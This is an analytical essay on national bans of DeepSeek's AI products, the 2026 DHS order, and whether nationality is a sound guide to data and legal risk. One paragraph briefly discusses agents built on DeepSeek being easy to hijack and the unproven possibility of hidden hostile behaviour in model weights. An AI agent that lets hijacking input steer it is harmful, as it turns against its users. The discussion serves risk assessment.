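| Date | Who must comply | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, for users in Italy | Processing of Italians' personal data |
| From January 2025 | State employees in Texas, followed by New York and Virginia | DeepSeek's app on government devices |
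| February 2025 | Australian federal government bodies | DeepSeek's products on government systems and devices |
| July 2025 | Czech public administration | DeepSeek's products and services |
| July 2026 (published in October) | US federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products developed with them |

Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compares the early American restrictions to the federal purchasing rule against Huawei's telecommunications equipment. The Department of Homeland Security's 2026 order is much broader than those early measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), it told agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, but agencies can request exceptions. The order does not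 cover national security systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that private use remains legal and that agencies will struggle to track DeepSeek inside other companies' products. The order applies to DeepSeek and its affiliates but not to Alibaba or Moonshot, although those companies are subject to the same Chinese laws.

*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the published reasons for the ban include DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could obtain sensitive American data. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security. China has itself blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

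### Whether a ban is evidence

A ban gives the public some evidence about a product, because officials may know things they cannot publish. Homeland Security says it acted after reviewing evidence and a recommendation from a federal security council. But the reasons reported in the press were already familiar in January 2025.

Governments also have good reason to ban a product whose risks are too low to worry a private person. An agency holds tax records and health files and can choose among many other chatbots, so even a small chance of a leak may outweigh the benefit of using DeepSeek. That reasoning does not apply to a student who uses the app to practise French.

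The timing of official acts partly reflects diplomacy. Homeland Security's order dates from 24 July 2026, but the public learned of it only in October. In February the government had withdrawn a list of Chinese firms that it considered military companies. *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026) places the withdrawal weeks before a possible visit by Trump to Beijing. In June the government issued a nearly identical list, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The evidence about the companies is unlikely to have changed enough to explain both decisions.

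A ban can also shape opinion regardless of the evidence behind it, because people who never read technical evaluations still see headlines about the ban. No study seems to have measured this effect. A pollster could do so by telling a random half of respondents about the federal order and then asking everyone whether they would use DeepSeek. The result is hard to predict, since the order may make people who distrust Washington more willing to use it. If bans do lower trust, later polls showing distrust of DeepSeek are not independent support for the bans.

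### Nationality as a stand-in for legal risk

Users can find out where a company is based, and this largely determines which authorities can compel it to act, even though users cannot inspect its servers or learn which official demands it has received. Chinese law binds Alibaba and Moonshot as much as DeepSeek, so users can make a reasonable guess about companies that no regulator has investigated.

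A Chinese developer cannot hand over data it does not hold. If a bank in Frankfurt runs Qwen on its own machines, for example, Alibaba does not receive the conversations. AI users who accept Chinese models only on servers outside China make this distinction, but the American federal order does not. It also covers products that other companies develop with DeepSeek's models, even where no Chinese server is involved.

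Supporters of the broader rule can reply that the weights themselves carry risks. The political lean remains when the model runs on another server, and agents built on DeepSeek are easy to hijack wherever they run. Buyers also cannot check what data the developer used to train a model. But the evidence for some of these risks is stronger than for others. Several tests have found the lean, though it is often mild in English. CAISI measured the hijacking weakness, but any badly protected model could have it. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer deliberately hid hostile behaviour in a model.

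People may also wrongly trust a product because it comes from a Western company, when it is built on a Chinese model and may share that model's political bias. The article in The Strategist proposes that governments make companies disclose which model their product is built on and test it for Chinese political bias. The same test would show when a Chinese model has little such bias.

Tests can replace nationality as a guide to how a model behaves, because anyone can run them on the model. But no test can show what data a government will demand from a developer's servers next year, so for users of DeepSeek's app, the company's location remains one of the best clues to whether a government could obtain their data.
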